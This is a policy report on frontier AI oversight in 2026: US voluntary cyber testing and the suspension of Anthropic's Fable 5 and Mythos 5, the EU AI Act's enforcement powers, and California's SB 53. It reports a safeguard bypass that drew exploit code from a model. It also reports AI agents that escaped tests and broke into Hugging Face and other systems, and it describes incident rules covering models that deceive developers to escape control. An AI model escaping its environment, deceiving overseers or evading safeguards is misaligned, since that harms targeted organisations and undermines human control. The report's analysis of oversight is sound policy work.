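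The tests are voluntary and measure how well models can carry out cyberattacks, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026). The White House invited AI companies to review the framework, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026). The White House had still not published the framework on 10 September, when CBS News (2026) reported on growing concern about the threats it was meant to address.

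By then a coalition of groups from the left and right was asking the government to publish the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the White House had largely left developers of open-source models out of the preview. A large company that has read the rules can plan its tests and release dates around them. A small developer has to guess whether its next model might qualify, and investors or customers may prefer a company that knows. The government would then have favoured incumbents even if no rule did, a form of regulatory capture that outsiders would find hard to detect.

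The NSA has good reasons to keep some of this secret. If it published its test tasks, developers could train on them, as Scale feared with DualChem, and the scores would mean less. Publishing the exact threshold might tempt a developer to make a model score just below it. The tasks might also reveal which weaknesses in American networks worry the NSA most, or what it knows about foreign hackers' methods.

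These reasons don't apply to the rules of procedure. The government could publish how a developer applies, how long each stage lasts, who may become a trusted partner and how to dispute a decision without helping an attacker. Budd makes a similar distinction, supporting the NSA's part in testing while asking the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible".

### Who checks the NSA's decisions

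In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it. No outside expert can catch a mistake. If the benchmark missed an important kind of attack, for instance, the agency would pass a dangerous model and have no reason to suspect a problem.

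Liu proposes that the Department of Defense appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These nonprofit organisations, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, work for government agencies under long-term contracts. They already have secure buildings, staff with security clearances, and experience in AI and cybersecurity. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Officials would still make the final decision, much as they do when outside assessors check cloud computing services for federal use.

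The proposal is practical, and it would help with the shortage of experts in government. Its main weakness is that the centres depend on the agencies that sponsor them. The Department of Defense, which includes the NSA, would appoint the assessors. A laboratory hoping to renew its contract might hesitate to criticise the NSA's benchmark. The centres would therefore be better at catching honest technical errors than at resisting pressure from the government. Letting assessors also send their reports to a congressional committee would reduce this risk without making the tests public.

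Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. This would cost little and matter a lot to businesses. A utility with early access to a covered model can repair its systems before attackers have the same tool, but an equally important utility without the right contacts may have to wait.

### The case for voluntary terms

The order expressly rules out using its testing provisions to create a mandatory licence or approval for new models. One advantage is that the administration could begin at once, whereas a licensing law would need Congress, which had not yet agreed even on the testing centre's budget. Voluntary terms are also easier to change when a test becomes obsolete. And a company that expects help with its security has a reason to share more than the law could require, including staff time and versions of a model without safeguards.

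The disadvantage is that a developer can decline testing when the stakes are highest. The Congressional Research Service describes this as a possible gap in coverage, and adds that the criteria may be so narrow that they miss important models. The scheme also helps little if the government finds a danger in an open-weight model only after its release, and it gives the government no leverage over Chinese developers.

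Whether participation is really voluntary depends on what happens to companies that displease the government, and Anthropic soon had some experience of that.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, a week after the order. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners working on cyber defence.

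At 5.21 p.m. on 12 June the government told Anthropic to stop any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. The directive did not mention American users, but the company had to switch off both models for every customer to ensure that it complied, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), posted on 30 June, that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The Congressional Research Service describes the measure as requiring Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model, which is right in effect but leaves out how it happened.

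The government used export controls, which usually serve to keep weapons and sensitive technology from foreign buyers. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig called this an escalation in the use of such controls on frontier models. The controls allowed the government to act within three days of a release, without a licensing law or the order's voluntary process.

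The directive gave no specific reason, and most of the technical detail comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in making the problem look small. Anthropic later reported that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic repeated the work with other models, several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the same exploit code.

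If those tests were sound, the bypass gave an attacker nothing new, but officials could not have been sure of that on the first evening. They had a report that someone had got past the safeguards on a model with exceptional hacking skills, which Anthropic says it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. A short suspension while experts checked whether the method worked for more dangerous requests would have been reasonable. A suspension of more than two weeks, for a reason the directive did not explain, is harder to justify.

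The South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) reported that the government let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects harmful requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported method more than 99 per cent of the time. However, it also blocked harmless requests from programmers more often.

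CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the case for the suspension looks even weaker, since the government's own researchers thought the original safeguards were strong. Their judgment seems to have had little effect on the decision. Transformer reports that CAISI had tested the model days before it went offline, but that the decision resulted from a struggle for influence among White House officials, cabinet members and business leaders.

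The episode also made it harder to tell voluntary testing from official approval. Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", in a post quoted by the Miami Herald. OpenAI said on 26 June that it would temporarily limit its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to customers approved by the government. The administration had requested this, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). The request was not an order, but OpenAI had a strong reason to agree because Anthropic's newest models had been offline for two weeks.

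### Deciding when a bypass is serious

Part of the trouble was that neither the government nor the industry had an agreed way to judge how serious a bypass was. Anthropic began work on a scoring method with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Their draft scores a bypass on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find.

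The Amazon method would score very low on the first measure, because weaker models could do the same things. A method that let a novice shut down power stations with a single prompt already circulating online would score high on all four. A scale like this could help officials decide whether to ask for a repair or order a suspension. But the companies that would have to withdraw their products are writing it, and they would benefit from a high threshold for suspension. NIST or another public body would need to test the scores against real cases before the government relied on them.

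Anthropic also went beyond the executive order by promising to give officials earlier access to its models and their safeguards, lend them staff and computing power, and quickly report serious bypasses. It said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, a stronger power than the order provides, but through a transparent and fair process that is set out in law and based on technical facts. The company objected to how the administration had used the power it already had.

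### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

Anthropic was already in a separate dispute with the Pentagon. It had asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and Gizmodo reports that it wanted to use the technology for "any lawful purpose". Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a measure that lets it keep a supplier's products out of defence work.

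Courts have disagreed about the government's designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, October 2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November.

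The government's concern has some basis. An army that relies on a model during a war would be in trouble if a developer that disapproved of a mission could change the model or switch it off. But the Pentagon could avoid that risk by buying from another company, without labeling this one a danger. The California ruling suggests that the label was partly a punishment.

The dispute began over the military use of models, but it also affects their testing. The NSA is part of the department that made the designation, so a developer that shares an unreleased model and its weaknesses with the NSA is sharing them with that department. Anthropic has continued to cooperate, but another company might reasonably disclose less if it feared that the government would use the information in a contract dispute. A developer's control over its model, which worried the appeals court, also lets it repair the model.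 Anthropic used that control in June to add the new classifier to Fable 5, as the government wanted.

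## The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI

Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from developers, order access to a model, fine the developer and take the model off the European market. The British and American testing centres lack these legal powers. Article 2 applies the Act to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is established. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the article with recent amendments. The Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, has had its full powers only since 2 August 2026 and has far fewer specialists in testing models than UK AISI.

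### Duties for all models and for the riskiest

A general-purpose model can perform many different tasks, and other companies can build it into their products. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, a model generally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can produce text, audio, images or video, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*.

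Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces the articles that set out the duties of providers, as the Act calls developers. Every provider must document how it trained and tested its model and give the documentation to the AI Office on request. It must also inform companies that build on the model, so that a firm selling software to hospitals, for example, knows the model's limitations. It must have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from the first two duties.

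The rules are stricter for models with systemic risk, which the European Commission describes as a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time. Providers of these models must evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, and must assess and reduce the risks they pose to the EU. Providers must also report serious incidents and protect the models against intruders. Open-source models in this class get no exemption. Providers don't need the AI Office's approval before releasing a model, but assess it themselves and answer for the assessment afterwards.

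### Why the Act counts operations

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A developer can estimate the number of operations before training begins, because training a typical language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 operations, or 9 × 10^24, which is just below the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens, the model would need 1.2 × 10^25 operations and exceed the threshold.

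Legislators based the threshold on training computation because it was the best measure available before a model existed. Researchers had found that models trained with more computation were generally more capable. A model's abilities can be tested only after it is trained, and experts disagree about what the tests mean. Training above the threshold was also expensive, so small companies were spared the heaviest duties.

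Training computation becomes a poorer measure of capability as developers learn to train models more efficiently. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, it would halve three times between August 2024, when the Act entered into force, and August 2026. A developer could then use an eighth of the computation, about 1.25 × 10^24 operations, to match a 2024 model that was right at the threshold, and the Act would not presume that the new model was risky. The threshold also does not count the extra computation that a model can use when it answers.

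The rules also leave a gap for modified models. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that alters someone else's model generally becomes a provider itself only if it uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. Removing the safeguards from an open-weight model takes a tiny fraction of that amount, so a company that does this generally would not become a provider.

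The threshold can also include too many models. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 above it by mid-2025, and some of the older ones are now well behind the best. A provider can argue that its model doesn't belong in the class even though it exceeds the threshold.

The Act has two remedies for these errors. The Commission can amend the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, and it can classify a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, using criteria such as test results and the number of users. The second remedy is more useful for small, dangerous models, but someone has to notice them first. The threshold is therefore a reasonable way to decide which models to examine first, as long as the AI Office has enough experts to examine some below it too.

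### How experts wrote the Code of Practice

The Act left the details of the duty to "assess and mitigate" risks, such as which tests a company should run, to a Code of Practice. The AI Office began the drafting in September 2024. Thirteen independent experts, mostly academics, led four working groups. Nearly 1,000 participants, including developers, other businesses, researchers, copyright holders and civil society groups, could comment on three successive drafts. National governments followed the work through their representatives on the AI Board. The experts delivered the final text on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the Act's deadline.

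The Code has chapters on transparency and copyright for all providers, and a longer one on safety and security for providers of models with systemic risk. Bengio was among the experts who led work on that chapter. A company that signs it must first write a framework that defines levels of risk by what a model can do and explains what the company will do as its models approach each level.

The company must then apply the framework to each model. It must always examine four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. By the time the model is released, the company must send the AI Office a report on its tests, its safeguards and its reasons for accepting the remaining risk. Independent evaluators must normally test the model too, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company searches and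 finds nobody qualified. After a serious incident, the company must make a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has the same duties and must show the Commission that it complies in some other adequate way. The main advantage of signing is that the company knows what the AI Office expects. Only compliance with a formal European standard would create a legal presumption that the company had met its obligations.

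### Who signed, and who influenced the text

Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and objected to the copyright rules in particular. Meta refused to sign any of it. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

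Campaigners thought the companies had too much influence. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained in April 2025 that the large developers had their own workshops with the experts, while most other participants had far fewer chances to be heard. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act objected to the third draft because it made assessing some risks to fundamental rights and democracy voluntary. The final text still gives companies more discretion over those risks than over the four they must always examine.

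The workshops made sense because developers know most about how their models work, and experts who never spoke to them would have written impractical rules. But the workshops also gave developers a better chance to remove rules that were practical but expensive. The resulting code resembles the safety frameworks that several signatories had already published, which helps explain why they signed. It goes further than those frameworks in one important way, because a company that drops its promises must explain to a regulator how it still complies with the law.

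### Which rules apply since August 2026

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, but did not change the dates for general-purpose models. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, notes that the law rolled back nothing already in force.

| Date | What starts to apply |
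|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models already on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Postponed rules for most high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Postponed rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

The amendments also gave the AI Office more work. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, the Office alone now oversees AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model. ChatGPT is one example. OpenAI therefore doesn't have to deal with 27 national regulators, but one small office is now responsible for some of the most widely used products in Europe.

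### From a request to a fine

The European Commission says its AI Office prefers to begin by holding "technical compliance dialogues" with providers, which it has done since 2025. The Commission can use its formal powers when these talks are not enough.

The mildest of these is a request for information, though a provider that ignores one or gives misleading answers risks a fine. The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm represents such providers and had found the Office very cooperative until then. The Commission didn't name the recipients. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reported that the Commission had left out some developers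 because it was already in close contact with them.

If the answers are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, the Office can evaluate the model itself after consulting the AI Board. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Office demand the source code, the parameters and all the access that the company's employees have. Interpretability research needs this kind of access, which UK AISI can obtain only if a developer agrees. The Office can also make the company switch off any logging of the evaluators' work, so that the company can't learn their methods.

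The Commission may appoint outside experts to evaluate a model. It must consider whether they share owners, managers or staff with a provider, and whether they have had contracts with one in at least the previous 12 months. This is a sensible protection against capture, but it could exclude some of the best candidates. Apollo Research, for instance, has worked with OpenAI to study covert behaviour in the company's models. The Commission would have to decide whether such experience outweighed the possible conflict of interest.

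A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts can also prompt an evaluation by sending the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. Its members serve for two years in a personal capacity, and no more than three may come from any one country, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. Its chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who also helps lead the World Internet Conference's safety programme, and Bengio is a member.

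In August 2025 MLex reported that the Commission was relying on the panel's alerts to investigate possible violations during the year before the Commission's own powers began. But the panel had only recently held its first meeting when that year ended, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The arrangement therefore did not exist for most of the year. The Office has since opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, which may help it learn about problems that neither the panel nor the companies report.

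Once the Office has found a problem, the Commission can require the provider to comply with the Act or reduce a risk. It can also restrict, withdraw or recall the model. In urgent cases it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if there is initial evidence of a violation and a risk of serious damage. On 11 September, after news of incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman pointed to the possibility of a recall (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

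The Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It must first send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The company can challenge a fine in the EU's courts.

### The first test of the powers

The Commission appears not to have opened formal proceedings against any provider by early December 2026. Its inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic are the closest it has come, and it has announced no findings from them. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes them as investigations, but the Commission can request information without opening a case.

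The inquiries concern agents that broke into other organisations' systems during tests in the summer. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews report. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told the Scientific Panel on 9 October that the Office's first requests covered external evaluation, how companies monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot escape (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026).

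Lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to such incidents, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry told Euronews that the Act's drafters had not foreseen agents escaping from tests. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Office would not police the testing itself, but that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into, has customers in the EU.

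The Act's text gives the Commission's position some support. Article 55 obliges providers to assess risks that may come from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. But that duty covers general-purpose models, and the Act's definition excludes models used only for research before they reach the market. Whether the Commission is right may depend on whether any of the models involved was already on sale. Only the Court of Justice can settle this, and a ruling could take years.

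At the October meeting, the panel's experts warned Virkkunen that the leading developers' security was inadequate and that many incidents might go unreported. If the exemption covers everything before a release, the Office will depend on companies to volunteer information about some of their most dangerous work.

### Three months to see Mythos 5

The Commission's attempt to examine Anthropic's Mythos models shows how long access can take. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the EU gained access to Mythos 5 after five months of talks. By June, Anthropic had offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, but on 12 June the American export controls barred all foreigners from Mythos 5. The Commission responded that such controls should not be discriminatory, according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not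 be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026).

On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, as The New Indian Express reported in *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). Anthropic's selected partners had received the model three months earlier. The export controls lasted 18 days, so they can't explain most of the delay. By 10 September Anthropic had also begun giving selected American organisations the next version, Mythos 5.1.

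ENISA gained this access through negotiation, and it has no power to punish a provider under the Act. The AI Office's power to order access had begun only on 2 August, and the Commission credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic for the access. The same spokesman said that OpenAI had already given ENISA its latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, which had come out that month. A European agency can get a new model quickly when the developer is willing.

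The Office's new power would not have given it access to Mythos 5 before the model's release. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act regulates only models on the EU market and excludes those still in research or development. A provider must notify the Commission when it knows a model will pass the computation threshold, so the Office may learn that a powerful model is coming. It can then ask to discuss the provider's tests and safeguards, but it has no clear right to test the model. A model offered only to American organisations might never come under the Act.

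An American order could block access to a model already on sale in Europe, as it could in Britain. The Commission has more leverage than Britain because the EU market is larger. But it could use that leverage only by fining the developer or removing the model from the market, and neither would let the Office examine the model.

### Enough people for the task

In June, Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, and that most had technical backgrounds, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. A Commission official later gave Soares slightly different figures: 145 staff, with 38 in AI safety and 34 in regulation and compliance. UK AISI, which has no law to enforce, has more than 100 technical staff.

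The Commission has asked for 38 more staff, but hiring them depends on the EU's 2027 budget. It has also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as the Office's lead scientific adviser. Outside experts can help with individual evaluations, but they can't replace permanent staff who know what a company said last year and notice when its account changes.

Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a French nonprofit, says about 35 people work on enforcement, and she would have them focus on the few companies with the most capable models. This is probably the best use of such a small team, although it would leave fewer people to look for dangerous models below the threshold.

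### Too slow, too burdensome or too weak

The criticism that the Act is slow is the easiest to support. The Commission proposed it in April 2021 and could not fine a model provider until more than five years later. Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, by which time many will be obsolete. Days before the new powers began, the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, complained that Europe had responded to the Hugging Face break-in with "silence".

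Defenders can reply that the fastest-changing details are in the Code, which the AI Office can update without new legislation, and that companies had begun to change their practices during the talks. That is a good answer to the fear that the rules will become outdated, but it does less to address slow enforcement. The Office still needs time to request documents, evaluate a model and hear the company's defence. Its only fast option is interim measures, which it has not yet used on a model.

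Industry's main complaint is cost. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral AI, asked for a two-year pause in applying the Act's main rules, though Mistral signed the Code soon afterwards. The heaviest duties fall on companies that could afford to train a model with 10^25 operations, and testing for dangerous abilities costs little compared with that training. But as computation gets cheaper, a fixed threshold will gradually cover smaller companies whose models are much less advanced than the leading ones. The Commission could prevent this by raising the threshold, as long as it also classified dangerous smaller models individually.

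The Trump administration objects to the EU's digital rules more generally. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation. SaferAI and other groups urged the Commission to use its AI powers "with confidence and resolve" anyway. Touzet expects the first three to six months to shape enforcement for years. If the Commission avoided fining American developers for fear of tariffs, it would have much less authority in practice than the Act gives it, because most leading developers are American.

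Critics who find the Act too weak point out that providers test their own models and decide whether the risk is acceptable. They are right that this leaves the first judgment to the company that profits from the release. Requiring a licence would move that judgment to the AI Office, but its safety staff of about 40 could not examine every important model in time. Under the present law, the Office could do more by evaluating a few models itself and comparing the results with the providers' reports. Providers that expected such checks would have a stronger reason to report their results accurately.

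## California's law on frontier AI

Under California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, developers write and publish their own safety rules and answer to the state if they break them. The law applies to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, leading developers that all have their headquarters in the state. It is also a rare case of an expert report on AI shaping legislation within months.

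### From a veto to a working group

In 2024 the state legislature passed SB 1047, a stricter bill by Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco. It would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. According to the bill's text on the legislative database LegiPlex, developers would have needed a way to shut such a model down, and from 2026 they would have had to hire an independent auditor every year. The industry fought the bill, and eight of California's members of Congress also intervened, an unusual step for a state bill, as Pho (2026) notes in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

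Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. An analysis by the California Assembly (2025) quotes his objection that the bill was not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". Newsom asked three scholars to provide such an analysis: Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Jennifer Chayes, dean of computing at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Their working group published a draft report in March 2025, received more than 60 responses and finished the report in June.

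### What the experts recommended

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) starts from the evidence dilemma and proposes rules that would produce more evidence. Under its "trust but verify" approach, the state would rely on developers' knowledge of their own models, but others would check the developers' claims. The report does not endorse any particular bill.

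The case for checking comes partly from history. Tobacco companies suppressed independent research into smoking, and oil companies had internal evidence of climate risks. Some people who commented on the draft thought the comparison unfair, because AI companies voluntarily publish safety reports. But voluntary disclosure had left large gaps. A 2024 index of 14 developers gave them average scores for openness of 31 per cent on how they reduce risks and 15 per cent on their models' effects in use.

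Bommasani and colleagues recommend that developers disclose more about their training data, safety and security practices, pre-release tests and the effects of their models. If outsiders tested a model, the public should know how much time and access they had, whether the developer paid them and whether they could speak freely.

Outside evaluators also need protection. Developers' terms of service often forbid safety research, so someone who finds a fault risks losing access or facing a lawsuit. The working group supports a "safe harbour" for researchers working in the public interest, a legal protection like the one cybersecurity testers have.

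Many existing whistleblower laws protect only people who report illegal conduct, but a company could release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law. The working group suggests that legislators consider also protecting people who report risks from legal conduct, and decide whether to cover contractors.

The report proposes requiring developers to report incidents and allowing users to report them voluntarily. It suggests defining an incident narrowly at first, so that trivial reports don't bury serious ones. The responsible agency could widen the definition as it learned more.

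### Doubts about the state's capacity

Several commenters on the draft questioned whether California had enough technical expertise to regulate AI, and pointed to its difficulties with earlier digital technologies. Some argued that with so little capacity, new safeguards could be useless or even harmful. A few doubted that meaningful oversight was possible at all.

The working group listed these comments among topics outside its scope. That was a serious omission, because its proposals depend on capable agencies. The group acknowledged that someone must continuously monitor and investigate incident reports, and cited an estimate that a federal system for reporting cyber incidents would cost billions of dollars over ten years. It also suggested that states could use federal expertise to run standardised tests, but by November 2026 the federal testing centre was itself short of money.

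### The provisions of SB 53

In July 2025 Wiener expanded a smaller bill to include many of the recommendations, according to the press release *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, exactly a year after the veto.

The law applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. A developer counts as "large", and has extra duties, if it and its affiliates also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. Bommasani and colleagues had advised against thresholds based on a company's size, because a fairly small company such as China's DeepSeek can build an influential model. The revenue test spares start-ups some paperwork, but a small company with a dangerous model also has fewer duties as a result.

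| Document | Who supplies it | When | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | Review every year; publish changes within 30 days | The public |
| Transparency report | All covered developers, with more detail from large ones | By the release of a new model | The public |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Large developers | Normally every three months | The state, in confidence |
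| Incident report | All covered developers | Within 15 days of discovery | The state, in confidence |

The safety framework must explain how the developer identifies and reduces catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law does not prescribe any particular standard, as the California Assembly points out, but it does require large developers to follow their own frameworks. It also prohibits developers from making false statements about catastrophic risks.

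Incident reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), better known for its work on earthquakes and wildfires. Developers must report four kinds of incident:

- theft of, or tampering with, a model's parameters that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that results in death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

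If people are in imminent danger, the developer has 24 hours to alert the authorities. According to the statute as published by Counsel Stack, an ordinary report gives the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model.

The whistleblower provision forbids retaliation against employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel. But late amendments narrowed who is protected, as Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The final text covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who notices a danger has to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

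Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, which apply only to large developers and are at most $1 million per violation. That maximum would be 0.2 per cent of yearly revenue for the smallest of these companies, compared with the EU's maximum of 3 per cent or more. A fine that small would matter mainly because of the bad publicity.

### What reached the law and what did not

The report's influence is clearest in the rules on incidents. As it recommended, developers must report incidents, members of the public may report them, and the law defines them narrowly. The state can share incident reports with the federal government, as the law firm DWT (2025) explains. However, legislators did not adopt the report's advice on widening the definition later. Cal OES cannot widen it, so the legislature has to amend the law when an unforeseen kind of incident occurs.

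The law also adopted the recommendation to disclose outside testing. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), large developers must describe how third parties were involved in assessing catastrophic risks, and can do so in the document they already publish with a new model.

SB 53 does not require outside testing, and it has no safe harbour for researchers. An earlier version would have required yearly audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. The advocacy group ARI objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides "no systematic way to verify compliance". The attorney general has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers or suspicion.

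The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* defends this restraint, arguing that disclosure leaves developers free to experiment while the state learns which risks are real. This is a good argument against detailed technical rules when the science is immature, but a much less persuasive one against outside checks, since the state will learn little from disclosures that nobody can verify.

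### The first year

Companies quickly produced documents in response to the law. Anthropic, for example, published a compliance framework in December 2025 that covers cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. It is harder to establish whether a company follows its framework. Companies write these frameworks themselves, so they can benefit from vague wording. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

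The public cannot yet see what developers have reported to Cal OES, because the office does not have to publish its anonymised summaries until 2027. The definition of an incident has already proved hard to apply. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer, the state said that the break-in did not meet the reporting threshold, according to Pho. In December the office of Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, still considered it unclear whether any incident that year had met the threshold, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026). Three of the four categories of reportable incident involve death, injury or a catastrophe, so most near misses could qualify only under the fourth, which covers deception.

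SB 53 gives its tasks to existing offices, whereas SB 1047 would have created a board for frontier models. Those offices compete with AI companies for a small group of experts. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) advises California on carrying out the law, including how to sort incident reports and how much detail frameworks should contain. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the paper, has since joined Cal OES. Cuéllar, who had also helped lead the 2025 working group, went to Anthropic, and one of the advisers went to OpenAI.

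### Proposals to strengthen the law

OpenAI asked California to expand the law's safeguards (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to propose changes, including a "kill switch" like the one in the bill vetoed two years earlier (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). Under the recommendations, released in November, the state would set minimum standards for all AI companies, require independent testing throughout a model's development and be able to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

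Legislators introduced two major bills on 7 December. Bauer-Kahan's Assembly Bill 1 would lower the threshold for catastrophic risk from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one. State-assigned evaluators would examine large developers, and Cal OES could suspend a model's training, use or release. SB 27, by Senator Josh Becker, would go further and let Cal OES limit the computing power that developers use for frontier research.

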